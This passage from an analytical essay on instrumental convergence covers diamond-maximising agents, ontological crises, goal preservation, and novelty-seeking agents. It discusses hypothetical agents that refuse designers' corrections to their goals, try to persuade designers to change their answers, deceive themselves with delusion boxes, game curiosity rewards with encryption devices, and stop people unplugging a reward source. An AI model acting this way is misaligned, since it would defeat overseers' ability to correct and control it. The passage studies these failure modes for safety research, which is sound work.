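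A learned concept of diamond might cover only stones cut like jewels. A solid diamond planet would not count as diamond under this concept, but an agent could carve it into gems and recycle the offcuts. If the agent was unsure whether the cut mattered, it could gather carbon first and settle the question later, though this would cause some delay.

Only the last row of the table changes the early plan much. If only naturally formed diamond counts, the agent has no reason to manufacture it. But the agent would still want natural diamonds to last as long as possible, and it could always spend more energy on protecting them. Its goal therefore still favours acquiring resources, as does the goal of keeping a button pressed in Arbital's example.

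### The total amount and the proportion in a jar

By contrast, an agent might want the highest possible proportion of diamond in one sealed jar at noon tomorrow. The jar contains 90 grams of diamond and 10 grams of graphite, so the proportion is 90%. If the agent can turn the graphite into diamond without opening the jar, the proportion reaches its maximum of 100%. Diamond outside the jar doesn't affect the proportion. Both agents have the same concept of diamond, including its borderline cases, but only the agent maximising the amount of diamond can always use more carbon.

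The word "proportion" is not enough to produce this difference, because the boundary matters too:

| Goal | In the sealed jar | In the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of diamond | At most 100 grams | Rises with every atom the agent converts |
| Proportion of diamond | At most 100%, which 100 grams achieves | Rises with every atom the agent converts |

If the total mass of matter is fixed, the proportion of the universe that is diamond is the amount of diamond divided by a constant, so an agent that maximised the proportion would rank plans in the same order as one that maximised the amount. By contrast, a goal about the amount of diamond in a jar is limited by how much the jar can hold.

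An agent may still use many resources when its goal has a maximum result. For example, it might want more equipment to raise its chance of reaching 100% by noon. Arbital therefore exempts an agent only if its goals can be satisfied with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and its utility function also penalises large side effects. Still, once the agent has done everything that could raise that chance, the jar goal no longer meets the extra-resources condition, whereas more resources would keep increasing the total amount of diamond.

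In "maximise the amount of diamond", the pressure to acquire resources comes mostly from the words "maximise the amount of". Under that wording, diamond counts wherever it is, and the goal sets no amount that would be enough. Soares's version of the goal is to "produce diamond", which one small crystal could satisfy. The training data in his example makes the goal a matter of quantity by labelling outcomes with the number of carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours.

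The argument gets some support from the fact that diamond is a material. Someone who wants to solve as many equations as possible might gain more from a better method than from a bigger computer. But a diamond maximiser can't rely on better methods indefinitely, because each extra bit of diamond requires more carbon atoms, at least as long as its model of the world includes carbon atoms.

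## What happens if the agent's idea of diamond stops fitting its picture of the world?

An agent that maximises diamond needs a way to identify diamond in its model of the world, and a capable agent will keep improving that model. Suppose its first model treats carbon atoms as indivisible, and it later discovers that they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its utility function counts indivisible carbon atoms, the agent can no longer tell how much diamond a plan would produce, because its new model contains no such atoms.

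In computer science, an agent's ontology is the set of objects and categories in its model of the world. An ontological crisis is a change in the model that leaves the agent's goal defined in terms of things the new model does not contain. Ontology identification is the designers' problem of specifying the goal so that the agent keeps pursuing the same thing in the world, however its model changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, compares the crisis to a devout Christian's loss of faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she needs a new basis for doing so, because the old one was the Bible.

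### An agent that believes only in indivisible atoms

According to Arbital, designers could fail to identify diamond because they don't know what it is ultimately made of, or because they know but can't find it inside the agent's model. The second difficulty is severe for AIXI, a theoretical agent with vast computing power that considers every program capable of predicting its sensory input. One of those programs may contain an accurate simulation of every diamond on Earth, but nobody has a general rule for finding diamonds in arbitrary code. If the designers instead told AIXI to maximise pictures of diamonds from its webcam, it would arrange for something to take over the webcam and show it those pictures.

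Arbital therefore describes a variant called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Each atom in its model has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. This would work in such a universe, but in ours the agent goes wrong in five steps.

1. It observes experiments whose results depend on nuclear and quantum physics.

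2. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows for that. It has to explain the results with indivisible atoms.

3. The simplest explanation of this kind is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows.

4. On this hypothesis, the diamonds that people wear are only data in the computer. The utility function counts carbon atoms in the universe outside the simulation.

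5. The agent picks whatever actions it expects to increase the amount of diamond out there.

Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do at the fifth step, because it isn't obvious what an agent inside a simulation could do about carbon outside it.

### Indifference and improbable worlds

An agent with a wider range of hypotheses can have the same trouble. Suppose it is almost certain that the universe is quantum-mechanical, but its utility function still counts only indivisible carbon. It then gives every quantum outcome the same utility, whether that outcome contains a planet of diamond or none at all. Let p be the probability that atoms are indivisible after all, V(π) the diamond the agent expects from plan π if they are, and c the constant utility of every other outcome. The expected utility of the plan is then:

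EU(π) = p × V(π) + (1 − p) × c

No plan can change the laws of physics, so p and the second term are the same for every plan. If p is above zero, the agent therefore ranks plans by V(π) alone, as it would if it were certain that atoms were indivisible. This is why Arbital treats a constant utility across a set of worlds as equivalent to giving those worlds no probability.

If p is exactly zero, every plan ties. The agent has no reason to gather carbon, stay switched on or protect its goal, so the argument for instrumental convergence no longer applies. But it also has no reason to avoid those things, so its behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. A program that runs the first plan on a list could run a destructive one.

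If p is tiny but above zero, the agent may still have nearly all its old reasons. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a million that atoms are indivisible and its instruments are wrong. In that case, mining a carbon-rich asteroid would yield a billion tonnes of diamond. The expected gain from mining is therefore 1,000 tonnes, compared with zero for doing nothing. A maximiser would mine the asteroid even though it was almost sure this would achieve nothing it valued. Any damage it did in the far more probable quantum universe wouldn't count against the plan, because every outcome there has the same utility.

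The result is different if the only worlds that matter to the agent are ones in which it lives inside a simulation run on a giant computer. Simulated asteroids would be worth nothing to it as material for diamond, but it might still use them to build telescopes and computers, and spend a long time looking for a way to affect the universe outside. That would give it some reason to survive and acquire resources, though nobody can say how many. If it decided that it could never affect the outside, all its plans would again rank equally.

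### Translating a goal from one model to another

An agent whose goal no longer fits its model of the world could translate the goal into the terms of its new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal needs a new definition. The designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensory input, which stays the same whatever theory explains it. De Blanc rejects that option because designers care about the room and not the thermometer reading, which an agent could manipulate.

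His method matches each state of the new model with states of the old one, and then applies the old utility function. The match need not be exact. If φ(o | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state o, the translated utility is:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Choosing φ is the difficult part. De Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one back again. One can test them by translating the present state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back. The translations are good if this prediction is close to the new model's own, and if the same holds when one starts from the old model. Matching states should also lead to the same sensory input. De Blanc scores each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and searches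 for the translations with the lowest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It believes that the corridor has four places, then discovers that there are five. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of his program, with rounded figures. The last column applies the same translation to another goal, standing one place from the right end.

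| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one place from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But translation can make an exact goal vague. The other goal had no borderline cases before translation, but afterwards the middle of the corridor becomes one, worth half as much as success.

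An agent that translates its diamond goal into a new model would keep its reason to seek resources if states with more diamond in the new model matched states with more diamond in the old one. De Blanc's method may not always produce this match. He applies it to models with a finite number of states, and the translated utility of any new state is an average of old utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Suppose an agent's old model contained a vault with room for ten diamonds, and the agent discovers a second chamber with room for ten more. Having twenty diamonds can't score higher than having ten did in the old model. If ten and twenty both translate as "the vault is full", the agent has no reason to fill the second chamber, though someone who wanted as much diamond as possible would fill it.

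De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and range of actions. He hoped the paper would start research on ontological crises and did not claim to have solved them.

### Goals that may have no translation

The corridor has a sensible translation because both models describe nearly the same thing. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal may have no such translation. It has to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls don't exist. Pärnpuu gives a more everyday example, a system that has to find someone's sister when that person has no sister.

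In these cases every realistic plan scores the same, so the result again depends on whether the agent keeps a little doubt. An AI that is entirely certain there are no souls has no reason to fill churches, but one that gives souls a one-in-a-billion chance of existing will go on filling them, since nothing else it could do affects its expected utility.

Bostrom and Omohundro both expect capable agents to preserve their goals, but Tegmark argues that improving their model of the world, which is also a convergent means, can interfere with this. An agent has reason to improve its model because doing so helps it achieve its goal, but it may then discover that the goal is undefined. He thinks the only goals certain to avoid this are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. An amount of diamond seems to be such a quantity, but AIXI-atomic's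 goal and de Blanc's temperature goal also used the physical terms of their day. Tegmark's guarantee therefore holds only if today's physical quantities are still part of the final theory of physics.

Tegmark also doubts that a physical goal for the whole universe can be exact. He argues that, quantum effects aside, it would have to specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time, and that there may be no end of time. An arrangement achieved earlier would usually not last. Yudkowsky's formula for diamond adds up the time that each carbon atom spends in diamond, so it doesn't need a final moment. But if the universe and some of its diamond last for ever, the sum is infinite. The formula would then rank a plan that preserved one diamond ring equal to a plan that turned a galaxy into diamond. The agent would have no reason to prefer the galaxy without a further rule, such as comparing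 the totals after a thousand years, a million years and so on, and choosing the plan that stays ahead.

### Giving the word "diamond" a new meaning

Most people would respond to the discovery of protons by redefining carbon in terms of them, as Yudkowsky's definition does. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says it has no candidate formula for doing this, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. It does suggest that a program could search each new model for objects that are built from six of one kind of part and bonded to four similar objects in a tetrahedron, or look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If rebinding works, the agent is an ordinary diamond maximiser again, and it needs carbon and energy for the same reasons as before.

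A commenter under the article thinks the problem is an artefact of the example. Diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write its definition into a fixed model of the world, which the commenter regards as an obvious dead end. An agent that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same process to work out what it refers to under a new theory. This objection is persuasive for agents that learn their concepts. People could still recognise diamonds in the same way after physicists discovered the nucleus. But an agent that learns its concepts would still need to rebind its goal. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered new physics, and it would have to rebind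 its goal then too.

While the agent is unsure what its goal now means, it has a reason to find out. Suppose it has 100 tonnes of carbon and two candidate definitions of diamond, each equally likely to be right, and no crystal fits both. If the agent guesses, it can expect to make 50 tonnes of the right crystal. If it first uses ten tonnes of carbon on research that identifies the right definition, it can expect to make 90. The difference is larger if it can't turn crystal back into raw carbon, because a wrong guess would then be permanent.

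The agent also has a reason to keep its options open. In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a forum post, a crowd that can't decide between two alternatives chooses the one that leaves it freer to change its decision later. For the diamond agent, this means keeping some carbon unworked. Collecting more carbon helps under both definitions, so it passes the test of doing better on every sharpening. Uncertainty about the meaning of "diamond" therefore delays the agent's use of resources more than its acquisition of them.

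Asking the designers may be the cheapest research available. Arbital prefers this to an agent that works towards a mixture of the possible meanings, especially when they call for different plans. But the designers' answer helps only if the agent's goal depends in some way on what they meant. If the goal is to make more of whatever the old formula counted, their opinion is no more relevant than a jeweller's. The agent also has to be able to find the designers. If it has defined them as objects made of indivisible carbon atoms, the crisis that removed diamond from its model has removed them as well. (The commenter's reply applies here too, since an agent that learned who its designers were could learn it again.)

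An agent that consults people may also try to influence what they tell it. If it can persuade the designers that graphite counts as diamond, it will have far less work to do. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of the concept as a fact about the past, which nothing it does now can change. Persuading the designers would then be pointless, just as bribing a witness doesn't change what happened. Even so, the agent's uncertainty about the concept gives it a reason to keep the designers available, but that reason lasts only until it has their answer.

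### Must an agent protect a goal that it is reinterpreting?

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* restates the usual argument for goal preservation, that an agent fixed on maximising its present utility function won't choose to alter it. This argument works only if the function ranks some outcomes above others. If an ontological crisis has left every plan with the same utility, the agent loses nothing by letting someone change its goal.

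A crisis can also make an agent protect a mistaken definition of its goal. Suppose the designers notice that their agent cares only about indivisible carbon, and offer to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. The agent judges this offer by its present utility function. If it thinks it may live inside a giant computer, it will expect its redefined self to make simulated diamonds and ignore the carbon outside the computer. It therefore has a reason to refuse the new definition. By contrast, an agent whose goal is "diamond, whatever diamond turns out to be" would welcome the definition as better information about what diamond is. It has a reason to protect the way it interprets its goal, but not any particular definition.

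Changing a goal is different from applying the same goal to new information. A reply to *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* points out that an agent that switches from making cups to making paperclips in 2025 may have had a single goal all along, which was to make cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards.

Tegmark is sceptical about goal preservation in general. He notes that people often change their goals as they learn, and that nothing suggests this stops above some level of intelligence. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet they use contraceptives, and he fears that an AI might likewise come to regard the goal its programmers gave it as banal. But on his own account, people are loyal to their feelings and were never loyal to their genes. The example shows that a designed agent may lack the goal its designers wanted, which is a different problem from an agent abandoning a goal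 it has.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for instrumental convergence relies on means-rationality alone. They argue that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take the means required for any goal the agent has.

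Imagine an agent that wants to grow a diamond, which takes two days. It does everything necessary on Monday, drops the goal that night and lets the crystal spoil on Tuesday. It took the means to its goal for as long as it had the goal. Keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. It claims only that an agent that drops its goal isn't making an error about means.

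Some philosophers hold a view of instrumental rationality that makes this easier to accept. On the wide-scope approach, rationality requires people either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end, so someone who gives up the end has met the requirement. Way defends this approach in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. A standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses, is that it treats intending the means and giving up the end as equally good ways of escaping incoherence.

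Critics of the timing argument say it gets Monday night wrong. The agent still wants the diamond then, and it knows that it won't get one if it drops the goal, so dropping the goal is like throwing away the furnace. Southan et al. anticipate this objection and reply that throwing away the furnace can make an agent fail at a goal it still has, whereas throwing away the goal can't. This reply works only if the agent's aim is never to fail at a goal it currently holds. If its aim is that the diamond should exist on Tuesday, dropping the goal and losing the furnace are equally bad for it.

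Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. If he is right, the agent could still be irrational over Monday and Tuesday together, even if it was not irrational at any moment on either day.

In decision theory, the answer depends on which utility function the agent uses to score the future. Let V₀ be its utility function now, V_t the one it will have at time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. It could maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

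- Σ V₀(s_t), which scores every later state by the present function
- Σ V_t(s_t), which scores each state by the function the agent will have then

Suppose the finished crystal is worth 10 by the present function. An agent that uses the first sum gets 10 on Tuesday if it keeps its goal and nothing if it drops the goal, so it has a reason to keep it. An agent that uses the second sum has no such reason, and it could do best by giving itself an extremely easy goal, such as the existence of at least one atom. A diamond maximiser of the usual kind uses the first sum, so the timing problem doesn't remove its reason to keep its goal.

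In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic argued that AI systems will plausibly score the future by their present values, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan agreed that this was plausible, but replied that the paper was only about whether instrumental rationality by itself requires an agent to keep its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rational agents have some bias towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are selected at random.

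If an agent expects to lose its goal, its reasons to gather resources weaken but don't vanish at once. A diamond maximiser that expected to stop caring about diamond in three years, and couldn't prevent it, would gain little from starting a factory that took ten years to build, unless someone else would finish it. It would still have a reason to turn whatever carbon it could reach into diamond within those three years.

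## Does the argument apply to maximising novelty?

The word "novel" doesn't specify who a thing must be new to, but researchers who design curious agents usually take it to mean new to the agent. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) likewise treat interest as a relation between an object and what an observer already knows.

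If novelty means what is new to the agent, the agent has to survive and keep observing to find more of it, unless a successor's discoveries count as the agent's own. A diamond maximiser lacks this reason to survive, because a factory it started can go on making diamonds after it has gone.

### Four measures of novelty

The simplest measure counts the different states an agent has visited. If s₁, s₂, …, s_T are its states up to time T, the score is:

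N(T) = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_T}|

The states an agent counts could be rooms, pictures on a screen or arrangements of particles. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that when there are more possible objects than an agent could ever meet, the count depends completely on which objects the agent groups together. An agent that counted every arrangement of the world's particles as a separate state would find each moment new, so it would score the same for a year of doing nothing as for a year of exploration.

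A second measure is prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation x_{t+1} from its present observation x_t and its action a_t, and scores its surprise:

r_t = −log₂ p(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t)

An observation that it thought had one chance in two scores one bit, and an observation with one chance in 1,024 scores ten.

Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true. If w(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation and w′(h) its probability afterwards, then:

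IG = Σ w′(h) × log₂(w′(h) / w(h))

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the one de Blanc used to compare models, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes that it can never be negative. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, instead define information gain as a fall in entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty:

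H(w) = −Σ w(h) × log₂ w(h)

The two definitions give the same expected gain, but they can differ for a single observation because a surprising result sometimes leaves an agent less sure than before.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the fourth measure, compression progress. Let L(D) be the number of bits an agent needs to store its data D, including the bits that describe its model. Its progress is how much shorter it can make that description:

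CP = L_before(D) − L_after(D)

Suppose an agent has recorded a planet's position on 1,000 nights, using 20 bits for each. It then finds an orbit that takes 500 bits to describe and leaves two bits of error per night. The record shrinks from 20,000 bits to 2,500, so the discovery scores 17,500.

These measures disagree most about noise:

| Measure | Noise source | Solved puzzle | Unexplored planet |
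|---|---|---|---|
| New states | High if every picture is a separate state | None | High until the agent has been everywhere |
| Prediction error | High for ever | Almost none | High, then falls as the agent learns |
| Information gain | None once the agent knows it is noise | None | High, then falls |
| Compression progress | None | None | High where the agent finds patterns, then falls |

Suppose a television shows one of 256 pictures at random each second. Even a perfect predictor gives each picture a probability of 1/256, so the agent scores eight bits of surprise every second for as long as it watches. If the agent is scored on the number of new pictures it sees instead, it will run out of them in about 26 minutes on average. But if each picture consisted of 1,000 black or white dots chosen at random, there would be 2^1000 possible pictures, and the agent would never see them all. A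 television can therefore eventually score higher than the planet by either of these measures, though the planet scores far higher by the other two.

### Agents that can change what they see

An agent might also raise its score by interfering with its own senses. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this possibility with an imaginary "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to show anything. In a second stage, they also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compared four idealised agents, all based on AIXI:

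| Agent | What it scores | With a delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it receives | Shows itself the maximum reward | Acts like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, preferably soon | Shows itself those observations | Depends on the goal, but it may look for a safe place first |
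| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Acts much like a survival agent, but cannot see the world |
| Knowledge-seeking | Hypotheses about the world that it has ruled out | Does not use the box consistently | Tries to survive and continues to explore |

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Ring and Orseau show that if honest work brings an average reward of r̄ on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent will use the box at the latest when it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box existing. With an average reward of one half, this threshold is two thirds.

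The knowledge-seeking agent has utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of every hypothesis that fits its history h, so it gains from observations that rule out hypotheses. The box can't help much, because it shows the agent only what the agent told it to show, which rules out nothing about the world behind the box. Laurent Orseau made the same point in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said that an agent can fake rewards but can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, since it already knows what it would be introducing.

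At the second stage, Ring and Orseau compare each agent with a survival agent, which scores a point whenever its code is still the original. In a simplified case, they argue that the reinforcement-learning agent's best plan is the same as the survival agent's. It can give itself full reward at every step, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code that would stop it doing so.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker "cannot be reduced to a survival agent", using a simpler agent that scores a point for each surprise. They assume that if the environment replaces this agent's code, the agent will receive only predictable input from then on. It has to stay intact to keep scoring, but it also has to find surprising things. Survival is therefore only a means to its goal, just as it is for Omohundro's chess robot. They add that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker more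 cautious.

They support this informally, presenting most of their conclusions as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. In their setting, an external, infinitely fast device runs the agent's code, so a knowledge-seeker has a reason to protect its code but no need for power or better hardware. The result therefore doesn't show that it would seek resources. On a real machine, losing power would stop its observations, as losing its code would.

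Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. Their recommendation is about self-deception, though, and an agent that doesn't deceive itself may still take a city apart to learn how it works.

### Noise, traps and risky experiments

Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that, for a certain class of time horizons, a knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores its world as well as possible. But he told Muehlhauser that this design works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. In environments with randomness, the agent may mistake noise for information and watch television static for ever.

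An example with two coins shows why. The agent knows that the first coin is fair, and thinks the second is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. It therefore expects heads with a probability of one half on the first toss of either coin, and that toss brings one bit of surprise. Each later toss of the fair coin brings another bit, though the agent learns nothing from any of them. After one toss of the second coin, the agent knows which kind it is, so later tosses bring no surprise. The fair coin is unpredictable because of noise in the environment, and the second because of uncertainty in the agent's beliefs, which Aslanides and colleagues describe as the two sources of unpredictability. An agent that scores outcomes by how surprising they are adds the two together.

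*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore presents an agent designed to maximise expected information gain. The paper shows that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. The agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

In a trap of this kind, nothing the agent does affects what it observes. A curious agent's goal is to gain information, and it would gain none in a sealed, dark room because it could already predict everything there perfectly. Orseau said in the interview that the knowledge-seeker gives no value to entering such a trap. Destruction also prevents an agent's actions from affecting its observations, so the agent has the same reason to avoid being destroyed or permanently switched off.

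This motive can lose to curiosity, though. Suppose an experiment would yield g bits if it went well, but has a probability q of destroying the agent before it learned anything. If the agent can expect R more bits from the rest of its life, the experiment is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) × (g + R) > R

With g = 3 bits and q = 10%, the agent should do the experiment if R is below 27 bits and decline if it is higher. The agent is therefore careful while it has a lot left to learn, but may accept serious danger for its last discovery once it has learned nearly everything. A diamond maximiser has no comparable reason to become reckless as it succeeds, because it still needs to protect the diamonds it has.

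An agent can avoid only the traps it has reason to expect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. This guarantee requires an agent to keep trying everything. If no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward for ever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They count the second outcome as incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world can normally find ways to come to harm.

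Some of these agents spend part of their time exploring exactly as a knowledge-seeker would. The theorem covers reward-seeking agents, so it doesn't prove that a pure knowledge-seeker will end up the same way. But it does show that a thorough explorer can be very unlikely to survive intact, even when it has every reason to. Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who already knows something about the environment.

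### When does the supply of novelty run out?

If an agent seeks information, its goal has a natural limit. Let H(w) be the entropy of its initial beliefs. Its expected total gain is the uncertainty it starts with minus the uncertainty it expects to be left with:

E[total IG] = H(w) − E[H(final beliefs)] ≤ H(w)

The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same bound to prove that an agent which explores in proportion to expected information gain will explore less and less.

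For example, suppose an agent knows that exactly one of ten islands has a volcano, and each is equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The first island it visits has a one in ten chance of having the volcano, in which case the agent gains all 3.3 bits. Otherwise it rules out one island and gains about 0.15 bits. After at most nine visits it knows the answer, and more fuel would not let it learn anything more about the question.

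The limit applies to the expected gain, and an agent can gain more than that if it is wrong about something it was almost sure of. If it assigns 99.9% probability to one hypothesis and 0.1% to the other, its entropy is about 0.01 bits, but discovering that the unlikely hypothesis is true would yield almost ten bits.

The limit can remain even if the list of hypotheses is infinite. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is exactly two bits, but if the probabilities decline slowly enough, it is infinite. Cohen and colleagues accordingly say that there is a finite amount to learn when the prior has finite entropy.

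A finite amount to learn doesn't imply a modest need for resources, for three reasons.

First, the amount of information to gain can be enormous. If the hypotheses are ten possible laws of physics, the agent can gain 3.3 bits. If they also cover whether each of a trillion rocks contains iron, and the rocks are independent and equally likely to contain it or not, the agent can gain another trillion bits but must examine every rock to do so. Both goals are acceptable ways to make "learn as much as possible" precise.

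Second, the last few bits can take the most resources to get. Two theories might differ only in what they predict at energies that require a gigantic particle accelerator. Learning which of two equally likely theories is right yields only one bit, but a maximiser with nothing else to learn would build the accelerator to get it.

Third, an agent that learns from imperfect instruments may never become completely certain. If it gives the wrong theory a probability of one in a million, it has about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty left, and it can expect one more measurement to remove some of that. The gain is tiny and the total is limited, but the goal can then meet the extra-resources condition, as the goal of keeping a button pressed does.

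The agent's reasons disappear only if it becomes completely certain, because all its plans then rank equally. This also happens to a diamond maximiser that is certain its kind of carbon doesn't exist.

The other measures have ceilings that the agent can raise:

| Measure | Ceiling on the total | How the agent can raise the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| New states | One for each step it takes | More steps, and enough memory for new states |
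| Prediction error, with a good predictor | On average, the number of observations times the largest average surprise each can bring | More observations, or sensors that take in more |
| Information gain | Entropy of its initial beliefs | It can't do so by learning |
| Compression progress | Size of its uncompressed data | More data |

The argument applies most clearly when novelty is measured by counting new states. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ states, so one more bit doubles the number. A program that keeps adding one to a number in its memory reaches a new state at each step. With 100 bits and a billion steps a second, it could run for about 40 trillion years before repeating a state. The agent therefore needs little extra memory at first, and gains more from time, energy and speed. A second machine that works through different numbers doubles the score if the states of both machines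 are counted. But if only the rooms in one house are counted, the agent can't raise its score once it has visited them all.

An agent could get around these limits by forgetting. If "new" means new to the agent's present memory, it can erase what it knows about the ten islands and count the same voyage as new again. This doesn't work if the agent scores its whole actual history. It also doesn't work if the agent scores the net fall in entropy, because the erasure adds the same 3.3 bits of uncertainty that the second voyage removes. But if the measure counts gains and ignores losses, it would reward the agent for repeatedly erasing and relearning the same facts. An agent with that goal would have a reason to erase its findings, though it would still need to preserve the part of its program that makes it seek them.

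### Cheap novelty

A machine told to seek novelty could find it more easily in the noisy television than in exploring planets or writing symphonies, which the person who set the goal probably had in mind. If the machine measures novelty by its prediction error and can change its predictor, it can also raise its score by making the predictor worse. A predictor that is always almost certain of the wrong picture would have a large error every time. Such an agent has a reason not to improve one part of its own thinking, which makes it an exception to Bostrom's claim about cognitive enhancement, though it would still benefit from planning well.

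Rewarding compression progress avoids the noisy television problem, because an agent never gets better at compressing noise. Schmidhuber presented this goal at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in a talk whose title called it the principle behind "Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor" (The New Atlantis, 2009). He suggested that an AI with this goal would do science and make art. During questions, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would make more compression progress by building a device that encrypts very simple data and then reveals the key.

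The device works in four steps.

1. It chooses a random key of, say, 256 bits and hides it from the agent.

2. It takes a million zeros, encrypts them with the key and shows the agent the result. The agent can find no pattern, so it needs about a million bits to store what it has seen.

3. It reveals the key. The agent can now replace the whole record with a short instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key, which takes perhaps 1,000 bits.

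4. The agent scores about 999,000 bits of progress, and the device starts again with a new key.

The device yields far more than the 17,500 bits from discovering a planet's orbit. It works only because the agent's computing power is limited. An agent with unlimited computing power could try every key and find the short description at once, so it would learn almost nothing new from the key. An agent rewarded for information gain would also get little from the device, but for a different reason. Once it knows how the device works and that the keys are random, each new key is just noise and doesn't change its beliefs about how the world works.

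Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, made a related objection, which he credits to Rayhawk, that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to people. He also thought that people like to spread out their rewards so they don't tire of them too soon. Both points show that the goal describes human curiosity badly, which is a problem for its designers. They don't make the goal incoherent or create a problem for the agent.

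An agent that can easily get novelty from a device may still interfere with the rest of the world, depending on how it adds up its score. Suppose it scores the total, and the device produces a million bits of progress a second. Left alone, the device will break down after ten years. With spare parts, a guarded building and its own power station, it will last for 1,000 years and produce 100 times as much. A maximiser would therefore secure these things and stop anyone from unplugging the device. It would also build a second device if it could take in the output of both.

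The agent has less reason to expand when its sensors limit its score. Suppose it scores prediction error and its sensors can take in a million bits a second. One television showing noise can fill that capacity, and a second adds nothing unless the agent also gets more sensors. Much like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent with its delusion box, the agent then gets the maximum score every second and can increase its total only by lasting longer. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent that needs a safe place for its delusions could hide, negotiate or eliminate threats, and an agent with a noisy television would have the same choices.

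An easy source of novelty therefore changes what the agent makes more than what it needs. The agent no longer has a reason to explore other planets, but they remain useful for power, materials and defence. An agent that maximised its average surprise per second of operation would have no reason to guard the power supply, because a short life in front of the television would have the same average as a long one. An agent that watches out of habit rather than as part of a plan also won't protect the power station unless it understands that the screen needs electricity.

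### Agents trained on curiosity alone

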